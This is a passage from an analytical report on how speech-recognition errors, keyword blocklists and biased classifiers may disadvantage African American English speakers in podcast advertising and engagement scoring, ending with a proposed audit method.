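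Both companies had a commercial interest in the result. Sounder sells the filter that did well, and Urban One earns money from ads that a blocklist would exclude. When Sounder announced the project, it had already concluded that older tools were "disproportionately flagging and restricting diverse voices" and that its own tool classified such content with "effective sensitivity". The figures may still be right, but no independent researcher appears to have repeated the comparison.

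A lower flag rate also doesn't prove better judgement, since a filter that approved everything would flag 0%. To check the 10% figure, people who know the dialect and the advertisers' rules would have to rate the same episodes without seeing the software's results. The case study reports no such test. Sounder's developers claim an F1 score of 85% on recordings of up to 15 minutes and compare it with a typical accuracy of about 80% for human moderators. But F1 and accuracy are different measures, and the developers don't break the score down by race or dialect.

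Independent evidence gives little reason to trust a model just because it considers context. Smith, Grossman and colleagues (2026), in *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles*, collected ratings of 4,352 news articles from three leading services, all of which advertise their use of AI. The services disagreed about whether an article was safe in 42% of the cases where all three had rated it. When at least one service found hate speech, the ratings for that category conflicted 87% of the time. The articles were text, so speech recognition played no part. Sounder wasn't among the services, and the study can't show which service was right. Still, an episode's rating may depend heavily on whose filter an advertiser uses.

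### Words transcribed wrongly

In the case study, a transcription error carried over into a risk rating when a speaker talked about people "beating up that brother". Sounder's recogniser transcribed the AAE pronunciation "dat" as "dead", and the filter then rated the passage as medium risk for death, injury and military conflict. The companies found several other errors on AAE but report a noticeably higher rating only for this one.

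The printed excerpt has 36 words, so the error adds less than 3 percentage points to its WER. A transcript can therefore be accurate by the usual measure and still lead to the wrong rating. Sounder reports an average WER below 21% on two popular shows that feature AAE, and says this is better than most major providers achieve. It doesn't give the competitors' figures or an error rate for any other group of podcasts, so the study doesn't measure an accuracy gap.

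Recognition errors can also help a podcast keep its ads. If a recogniser turned "shot" into "shop", a blocklist would miss the word. More errors therefore don't necessarily mean more blocking. Researchers could test how errors affect blocking by repeating the tutoring study's comparison of human and automatic transcripts, this time running an ad filter on both.

The trade press has since blurred this distinction. Podnews' *Unplugged* (2023) attributed the 92% to tools that didn't recognise "bomb" as praise and that mistranscribed speech because of the speaker's accent. The "bomb" example isn't in the case study, and more accurate speech recognition wouldn't fix that error.

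### Words transcribed correctly but misclassified

Publishers of written articles have the same problem with slang, even though they don't need speech recognition. In Digiday's *Black-owned publishers say they still suffer from discriminatory keyword blocklists, miscategorized content*, executives at Black-owned publishers complained that advertisers block words such as "dope", "slay" and "bomb". One publisher lost ads on an article about a Black fashion shoot because it contained "Black" and "shoot". The executives estimated that between 15% and 37% of their traffic was blocked at times. DoubleVerify, one of the rating companies, denied that a single slang word could change how it classifies a page.

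Models that learn from examples can also treat dialect as a sign of offence. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two sets of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. One classifier marked 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the inoffensive tweets in English associated with white users. The team also tested Perspective, a public tool from Google's parent company that scores text for toxicity. It scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95% and "I saw him yesterday" at 6%, although AAE speakers would understand both as harmless.

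Part of the bias came from the people who labelled the examples. When Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether AAE tweets could offend anyone, 42.5% of the answers were "yes". When they told other workers which dialect the tweets were probably in, the share fell to 33.1%. A classifier trained on the first set of answers will rate AAE as more offensive than its speakers mean it to be. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same tendency in classifiers trained on five collections of tweets (*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, 2019).

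Later tests suggest that the problem has outlasted these early classifiers. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran a widely used toxicity model on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard English, which scored 0.28 and 0.15 on average. But Ghimire didn't match the tweets by content and assumed that all of them were harmless, so some of the difference could be because the AAE tweets were more toxic. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services and found that they often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services also flagged too many replies that opposed hate speech and too many reclaimed slurs, which the targeted group has adopted for its own use.

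Large language models have not solved this either. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. The researchers measured agreement between the systems and the community with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

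A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across the three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, nearly all the values were negative, and the highest was 0.04. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its developers had built it to check conversations with chatbots rather than social media posts.

Chance and Chang also told the systems that reclaimed language was acceptable. With this instruction, Google's ShieldGemma gave lower risk scores to both reclaimed and hateful slurs. It flagged fewer harmless posts but was more likely to miss real abuse, which is why Sounder's 10% needs a check against human ratings.

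Swearing in general seems to be easier to classify than reclaimed slurs. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, review a 2021 test in which four models classified harmless profanity almost perfectly but got only about 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs right. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that the training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly slurs. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes safety software.

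Context models also differ less from keyword lists than Sounder's marketing implies. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares three AI safety filters with a list of banned words and finds agreement (kappa) of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.50. Some agreement is expected because sentences with banned words are more often harmful. Still, a filter can use context and be strongly influenced by individual words.

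None of these researchers tested podcast filters. People often spell tweets as they speak, but transcripts usually have standard spelling, so a transcript wouldn't show a classifier that a host said "dat". It would still include the slang and, if the recogniser preserved it, the grammar. Better speech recognition could even make this kind of bias worse by preserving reclaimed slurs or AAE grammar that a poorer recogniser would have garbled or rewritten.

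### Topics that advertisers avoid

Some episodes lose ads even when software transcribes and classifies them correctly, because advertisers avoid the subject. Adalytics' *Tens of thousands of news articles are labeled as unsafe for advertisers* cites a Vice Media Group analysis which found that coverage of George Floyd's death and the protests that followed earned 57% less than other news in June 2020. Vice blamed advertisers who blocked the subject. The Markup's *How We Discovered Google's Social Justice Blocklist for YouTube Ad Placements* (2021) reports that Google stopped advertisers from using 83.9% of a list of racial and social justice terms to find videos for their ads. The blocked terms included "Black excellence".

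Such rules apply to everyone who discusses the subject. Reuters, a general news agency, took part in a test with the rating company Integral Ad Science. According to AdExchanger's *Keyword Blocking Demonetized More Than Half Of Reuters' Brand-Safe Stories*, a typical blocklist would have blocked 54% of the news pages that the company's context tool had approved, but only about 4% of the approved lifestyle pages. Subject matter can evidently have a large effect on blocking even when dialect does not differ.

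Black creators still lose more if they discuss these subjects more often, as Urban One's hosts apparently do. Whether that is unfair depends on what one thinks advertisers owe people who cover racism, so better speech recognition can't answer the question.

It's also unclear how many ads keyword lists block today. Integral Ad Science told AdExchanger that keywords alone block 0.25% of the ads it handles. An executive at Reuters said advertisers use long blocklists "in the majority of cases". Both statements could be true if most advertisers combine keywords with other tools.

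### Lost advertising and who gets heard

A suitability rating estimates whether an advertiser would object to an episode, not whether listeners will stay. A true-crime episode can keep nearly all of its audience and still be rated high risk for violence. Evidence about ad filters therefore can't show that transcription errors distort predictions of listener retention like those in Spotify's study.

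Lost advertising could nonetheless affect engagement indirectly. Losing an advertiser doesn't lower an existing episode's stream rate, but it may leave the show with less money for producers, guests and promotion, or cause it to close. Digiday describes a pharmaceutical company that had blocked a Black-owned lifestyle site because its domain name contained "bomb". The campaign underperformed, and the company didn't renew its deal. Hosts may also change what they talk about. RJI, a journalism institute, warns that blocklists can pressure newsrooms to avoid certain stories. If some shows stay small as a result, researchers who study only popular podcasts will have fewer of them in their data.

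Other parts of the advertising market could have the same effect. In Digiday's *How Group Black's Kerel Cooper is trying to solve programmatic's bias problem*, Cooper, who sells ads for Black-owned publishers, explains that automated buying systems search for the largest supply of ad space at the lowest price. This puts small publishers at a disadvantage even when a filter classifies their work correctly.

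Most hosts of the most popular podcasts are white, and most are men. The *Podcast Report*, a Spotify-supported study by the University of Southern California's Annenberg Inclusion Initiative, covers 592 popular podcasts of 2024. In the top 100, 77% of hosts were white, 22% were from underrepresented racial or ethnic groups, and nearly two-thirds were men. Women of colour made up 7% of hosts in the top 100 and just over 8% across all 592, according to the Initiative's *Women of Color in Podcasting*. Michigan Public's *Bros really are dominating podcasting* (2025) reported that nearly three-quarters of the guests on the top 100 were men.

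These figures don't give a separate share for Black hosts, and they can't show whether ad filters contributed to the imbalance. The Annenberg Inclusion Initiative's *Inequality in Podcasting* lists advertising and marketing support among the topics that still need study.

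## How transcription errors and audience bias could change an engagement score

An engagement score could favour some groups of speakers over others for reasons largely unrelated to each other. Transcription errors can change the word counts a model uses to calculate the score. Listeners may also stay or leave partly because of who is talking, and a model trained on their behaviour will learn this. Once a platform acts on its scores, it can change who hears a show and how the host speaks. An analyst therefore can't infer from a gap in word error rate (WER) how large the gap in scores will be, or which group it will favour.

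### The same words with different error rates

The error rates from the tutoring study can serve for an invented example. Ezema and colleagues found that Whisper dropped 10% of white tutors' words, replaced 10% and added another 18%. For Black tutors the figures were 13%, 14% and 21%. Imagine two podcasters who say exactly the same 1,000 words, one with each set of error rates:

| Number of words | With white tutors' error rates | With Black tutors' error rates |
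|---|---|---|
| Transcribed correctly | 800 | 730 |
| Replaced | 100 | 140 |
| Dropped | 100 | 130 |
| Added | 180 | 210 |
| Total in the transcript | 1,080 | 1,080 |

The WER is 38% for one podcaster and 48% for the other, but the transcripts are equally long. Errors multiply the number of words by

1 − D + I

where D and I are the shares of words that the recogniser drops and adds. This comes to 1.08 for both. If both hosts speak 150 words a minute, a program that counts words will measure 162 for each, and the accuracy gap will have no effect on their measured speed.

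If the second host's extra errors were instead all dropped words, the recogniser would drop 20% of the words, replace 10% and add 18%. The WER would still be 48%, but the measured speed would be 147 words a minute. Podcasts with fast speech tended to keep more listeners in Spotify's study, so a model trained on such data would probably lower this host's score.

Suppose that 4% of the words both hosts say are positive, such as "great" or "love", and that 1% of the words the recogniser produces by mistake happen to be positive. The first host's transcript contains 32 of the 40 real positive words plus about 3 accidental ones, or 3.2% of its 1,080 words. The second host's transcript contains 29 real ones and 3 or 4 accidental ones, or 3.0%, so the second host gets a lower positivity score for identical speech.

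More generally, if w is the share of words in the transcript that the speaker really said, p the true share of positive words and q the share among the recogniser's mistakes,

measured share = w × p + (1 − w) × q

Here w is 74% for the first host and 68% for the second. The difference between their measured shares is the difference in w multiplied by (p − q), so which host scores higher depends on how many of the mistaken words are positive. If 4% of them were positive, the measured shares would be equal. If 8% were, the second host's share would be higher, at 5.3% against 5.0%. In the study of nurses and patients, Amazon's general recogniser inflated scores for positive emotion, and more so for Black patients.

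The formula also shows that errors lower the score most for hosts who are unusually strong on a feature that raises it, because errors pull every transcript towards the same average. Suppose 1% of the wrongly transcribed words come out positive. A host whose actual words are 6% positive would measure 4.7% with the first set of error rates and 4.4% with the second, while a host at 1% would be unaffected.

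### Which words go wrong

A recogniser is more likely to get some words wrong than others, although the example assumes that all words are equally likely to be wrong. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) examined an open-source recogniser's mistakes in transcribing 13 men with non-standard British accents. About 10% of the transcribed text was wrong. Most errors were substitutions, often of verbs and proper nouns, and most of the wrong words sounded similar to the right ones.

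Verbs may appear often among the errors simply because people use a lot of them, so *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) compares each word class's share of the errors with its share of the speech, averaged over four recognisers. Nouns were the hardest class to recognise in every collection of recordings, while the other classes had no consistent pattern. Nouns convey much of a podcast's subject matter, so features that depend on it are probably more vulnerable to transcription errors than WER suggests.

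The match between a podcast's description and its transcript is such a feature. Reddy and colleagues measured it with the cosine similarity, which compares two lists of word weights a and b:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Words are weighted by rarity, so those that occur everywhere count for almost nothing. If a description and a transcript both contain three equally weighted words, "witch", "witchcraft" and "Wednesdays", and no others that count, their similarity is 1. If the recogniser writes "which" for "witch", the transcript loses one of the three words and gains one with almost no weight, so the similarity falls to 0.82. It falls to 0.67 if the wrong word is itself rare, such as an odd spelling of a guest's name.

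Errors will rarely create a match by accident. Of all the features in Spotify's study, matching is the one where more errors are most likely to lower the score, because podcasts that kept their listeners had closer matches at every level of popularity. The sample transcript from *Witch Wednesdays* also suggests a limit to this effect. The recogniser got the show's title wrong and turned the hosts "Steph and Tara" into "Stephen Tara", but transcribed "witchcraft" correctly.

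Transcription errors can raise or lower the measured variety of a host's vocabulary. Reddy and colleagues measured this variety using entropy. An eight-word text that contains one name four times and four other words once each has an entropy of 2. If the recogniser spells the name in two ways, twice each, the entropy rises to 2.5. If it always replaces the name with one of the other four words, the entropy falls to about 1.5. A recogniser that garbles a name in several different ways will therefore make a host's vocabulary seem richer, while one that wrongly repeats a phrase will make it seem poorer.

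Reading grade depends partly on punctuation that nobody spoke. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, one of the two that Reddy and colleagues used, is

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

If a speech recogniser leaves out every second full stop, turning 10-word sentences into 20-word ones, the reading grade rises by 3.9 school years. Word error rate usually ignores punctuation, so an audit based on it would miss this. Nobody appears to have tested whether recognisers punctuate some dialects less accurately than others. This is a serious omission because reading grade made one of the largest contributions to Spotify's style-based predictions.

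### Errors that raise a score

Some transcription errors would raise a podcaster's engagement score. In Spotify's study, swearing was associated with low engagement. Suppose swear words make up 1% of each imaginary host's words and the recogniser never adds one by mistake. The measured shares are then 0.74% and 0.68%, so the host with more errors appears to swear less.

Losing swear words from a transcript can offset the loss of positive words. If a model subtracts three times as much for each percentage point of swearing as it adds for each percentage point of positive language, the two effects cancel and the hosts get equal scores. If it subtracts more than that, the host with the worse transcript scores higher.

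Leaving out fillers could also change an engagement score. In what they describe as a small qualitative analysis, Reddy and colleagues found that "um", "okay" and "gonna" were among the best predictors of low engagement, and "you know" and "kind of" among the best predictors of high engagement. A recogniser that leaves out every "um" would therefore inflate the scores of hesitant speakers. Since men use more filled pauses on average, it would probably inflate men's scores more than women's.

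A recogniser may keep "gonna" for some speakers and write "going to" for others, and a model that counts words would treat the two versions as different speech. Koenecke and colleagues standardised "gonna" before scoring, so their word error rates don't measure this difference.

Speech recognisers can in effect translate a dialect into the standard language. *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (2025) tested software that classified German dialect sentences by topic or by what the speaker wanted. On Swiss German, the text classifiers worked well when the recogniser's output was close to standard German and badly when it was far from it, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 in absolute value. The researchers also read the output for 125 German and Bavarian sentences and found that transcripts with many errors often still contained the keywords.

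A recogniser that rewrites African American English (AAE) as mainstream English could raise a host's engagement score, even though the rewrites are errors and the host might reasonably object to them. They would make the host's transcribed language less distinctive, and less distinctive language was associated with high engagement. When a recogniser produces nonsense instead, the transcribed language becomes more distinctive and the score would probably fall.

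### Listeners' own preferences

Perfect transcripts would leave another possible source of unfairness untouched, because a model learns from what audiences did. Consider two shows that people like equally well. Among new listeners who share the host's dialect, 85% stay for five minutes, and among everyone else, 60% do. The only difference is who tries the show. Suppose 80% of new listeners speak mainstream English and 20% speak AAE. The stream rates are then

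mainstream host: 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 60% = 80%

AAE-speaking host: 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 60% = 65%

In this example, the host from the smaller community has a stream rate 15 points lower, even though neither audience is more prejudiced than the other. A model trained on this data would learn to associate words common in AAE with low engagement. Better speech recognition could strengthen the association, because those words would appear more often in the transcripts.

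No one seems to have measured whether this happens with podcasts. The nearest evidence comes from TED talks, where viewers choose among 14 labels such as "courageous" or "longwinded". Acharyya and colleagues collected nearly 6 million ratings of 2,383 talks. For each label, they worked out which talks had an above-average share of ratings (strictly, above the median) and compared groups of speakers:

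difference = P(above the median | men) − P(above the median | other speakers)

Men scored higher on "fascinating", and other speakers scored higher on "courageous". The team calls these differences biases, but it compared different talks, and men may have chosen different subjects. The comparison therefore can't separate viewers' prejudice from differences in the talks themselves.

To get around this, the team asked how a talk would have been rated if the speaker's race or gender had been different but their skill and background had been the same. Answering that requires assumptions about how race and gender affect what people say. The researchers built three versions of their causal model, including one in which gender has no influence on the transcript, and averaged the predictions. This makes the result less dependent on any one version, though no one can tell from the ratings which version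 is right.

A platform that used the same method would also have to decide whether its score should forecast the stream rate or correct for audience bias. A corrected prediction estimates how listeners would behave if they ignored race and gender, so it will forecast the stream rate less accurately if they don't. Correction can also make a gap larger. *Fairness in Rating Prediction by Awareness of Verbal and Gesture Quality* reports that after training for fairness, the gender gap in predicted "longwinded" ratings was larger than the gap in viewers' real ratings.

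Evidence on race is more limited. *Detection and Mitigation of Bias in Ted Talk Ratings* (2020) reports that ratings of "beautiful" and "courageous" varied more for non-white speakers, and interprets this as viewers being less sure of their judgement. The wider spread could equally mean that the talks varied more. Small groups also make differences harder to detect. One set of 1,980 talks has 1,573 by white speakers and 147 by African Americans, so the two groups' shares of above-median talks would have to differ by about 8 percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

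Studies of politicians provide some evidence that audiences respond to voices as well as words. *Potential and pitfalls of audio as data for political research* describes an analysis of German election debates in which Angela Merkel did worse with audiences when she showed anger and better when she showed happiness. It also cites research linking the pitch of candidates' voices to how voters perceive them. These results make a similar effect on podcast listeners plausible, but they don't show how large it would be, because voters judging a candidate have different aims from someone trying a new podcast.

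An experiment by Kadoma and colleagues comes closer to online media, and it tested accent and transcription errors together. The researchers took one-minute excerpts from four TED talks by South Asian men and used AI to give each speaker either an American or an Indian accent. Viewers saw accurate subtitles or faulty ones from Google Meet, whose transcripts of the clips had an average WER of 31%. They then rated the speaker from 1 to 5:

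| Accent | Accurate subtitles | Faulty subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| American | 3.88 | 3.43 |

Faulty subtitles lowered ratings of the speaker by about half a point and ratings of the content by 0.3 to 0.5 points. Accent made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected lower ratings for the Indian accent because earlier studies found that people see speakers with non-standard accents as less credible. The confidence interval for this difference runs from about −0.27 to +0.16 points, so the study could have missed modestly lower ratings for one accent. The researchers also suspect that the artificial American voices kept traces of an Indian accent.

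An earlier experiment by Kim and others found no effect of subtitle errors on how people perceived the speaker, so the evidence is mixed. If the newer result holds, transcription errors can affect the audience directly when people read captions. This probably matters more for video than for audio-only podcasts.

### Recommendations, advice and changed speech

If a platform recommends low-scoring shows less often, they will probably get fewer listeners, whatever their quality. The stream rate might not show this loss. Popular shows had slightly lower stream rates in Spotify's data, so a show that lost recommendations could keep a high stream rate while its audience shrank. Reddy and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Holtz and others, who found that recommendations driven by engagement became less diverse but didn't examine which kinds of content gained.

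Engagement scores can also shape the advice podcasters get. A host who tried to copy the high-engagement shows in Spotify's study would speak faster, swear less and avoid unusual words. For someone who speaks AAE, that could mean moving towards mainstream English. The study found only correlations, so the change might not attract more listeners.

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, had 30 African American users keep a diary for two weeks, and 28 of them (93%) said they had modified their speech to get better results from voice technology. Of those 28, 15 agreed that they had to do so because the technology doesn't understand people from their racial group, and 9 disagreed. The 93% figure can't be generalized to all Black users, because the researchers recruited only people who had experienced errors and blamed those errors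 on the way they speak.

*This Wasn't Made for Me* covers a larger group, 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects at four sites. In Atlanta, where most participants were Black, 58% said they changed how they spoke or switched dialect when a system failed. A Gulf Coast participant said of voice technology, "I put on my white voice when I use it". About half of all participants said they stopped using the technology when it failed. Since they all also reported using it regularly, many presumably meant they gave up on the task at hand. The sample wasn't random either, and it had no comparison group of mainstream speakers.

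People talking to a phone find out within seconds when it gets their words wrong. A podcaster may never see the transcript behind a score, so these studies don't show that podcasters adapt in the same way. If hosts did start speaking differently for the software, the measured accuracy gap would shrink, and auditors would record an improvement that came from the hosts' effort.

### Reasons to expect little effect

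A platform can observe the stream rate without a transcript, which protects a show that already has an audience. This doesn't help a new episode, for which the platform has only a prediction. Training a model on automatic transcripts and accurate stream rates could also help it learn to allow for transcription errors. This may partly explain why Hickman and colleagues found no meaningful bias in interview scores, although a similar approach did little for the tutoring tool.

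Errors may also average out over long texts. Proksch, Wratil and Wäckerle (2019), in *Testing the Validity of Automatic Speech Recognition for Political Text Analysis*, argue that automatic transcripts are good enough for methods that count words and ignore their order. They also provide a program that simulates transcription errors, so researchers can check whether such errors would change their results. *Political corpus creation through automatic speech recognition on EU debates* (2023) reports that human and automatic transcripts gave similar results with Wordfish, a program that infers political positions from word frequencies. It also warns that open-source recognisers often get names and political terms wrong.

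A longer transcript reduces only the random part of the error. In a ten-minute transcript of 1,500 words, chance alone moves a 4% share of positive words by about 0.5 percentage points, and in an hour-long transcript by about 0.2. The gap of 0.19 points between the two imaginary hosts stays the same however long they talk, because one host's transcript always has a smaller share of correctly transcribed words. The actual random variation is larger than these figures because errors within a transcript are not independent, as *Using AI to Summarize US Presidential Campaign TV Advertisement Videos, 1952-2012* (2025) points out.

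If transcription errors lowered one group's scores by a tenth of a standard deviation, chance could easily hide the effect in a single episode. Across thousands of episodes, however, the share of that group's shows in the top half of scores would fall from 50% to 46%. Researchers could detect this in a simulation if they gave each group its own error rates instead of using one rate for everyone.

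The accuracy of transcripts of professional audio is a better reason for optimism. The campaign advertisements had only about 3 errors per 100 words, mostly minor spelling differences or pronoun errors that left the meaning intact. But a scripted advertisement is much easier to transcribe than a conversation, and Harris and colleagues found far higher error rates for podcasts in minority dialects.

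Low error rates also don't guarantee a small distortion. On recordings of people reading prompts, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a WER of 2.8% for white speakers and 8.5% for Black speakers. If all those errors were substitutions, the two hosts' measured shares of positive words would be 3.92% and 3.75%. This 0.17-point gap is almost as large as the one from the much worse tutoring transcripts, because the gap depends more on the difference between the groups' error rates than on their overall level.

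Finally, some models work directly from audio. This avoids transcription errors, but the model can infer a speaker's likely race or gender from the voice. Kadoma and colleagues cite research in which speech models associated positive words more with white Americans than with Black Americans, and more with American accents than with others. Ezema and colleagues cite the same work as evidence of bias in Whisper's internal representations. A model that uses audio could also learn listeners' prejudices about voices more easily than one that uses only text.

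### An audit that could measure it

A direct test would use human and automatic transcripts of the same episodes. Researchers would first ask hosts and regular guests to describe their own race, gender and dialect. They would also need to know who speaks when, since one episode can include people from several groups.

People familiar with each dialect should write the human transcripts and include fillers, swearing and dialect grammar. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers still need to learn how African American users want their speech written down. The auditors would have to agree on this with the speakers, because spelling "gonna" as "going to" can change a score. Two people should independently transcribe some of the episodes to show how much scores vary between careful human transcripts.

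The researchers would then run the same engagement model on both versions of each episode:

change = score from automatic transcript − score from human transcript

carry-over = average change for one group − average change for the other

With the tutoring study's counts, this gives −2.9 percentage points for Black tutors relative to white tutors. Each episode is compared with itself, so differences between the groups in subject or quality largely cancel out. Some remain because the effect of an error depends on the words around it. The auditors should therefore report the scores along with the changes in individual features and the rates of dropped, replaced and added words.

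The work would be affordable. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and the changes have a standard deviation of 10 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a carry-over of 3 points, the researchers would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 / 3)² ≈ 174

episodes per group, each from a different show. With ten minutes of each episode, that is about 58 hours of audio for two groups. Comparing Black and white women and men separately would take at least twice as much.

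A model could still be biased even if errors changed every group's average score equally, since they could lower the scores of a group's best shows and raise those of its worst. The auditors should also check how well the scores predict real stream rates within each group, and how often the model puts a show in the bottom half when its stream rate is in the top half. Only the platform has the stream rates, so outside researchers would need its cooperation.

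To study audience bias, researchers would also need to compare stream rates among listeners from different communities, or play people the same words in different voices, as Kadoma and colleagues did. To measure the effect on exposure, a platform could randomly base each episode's recommendations on either its human or its automatic transcript, then count the new listeners each episode reaches.
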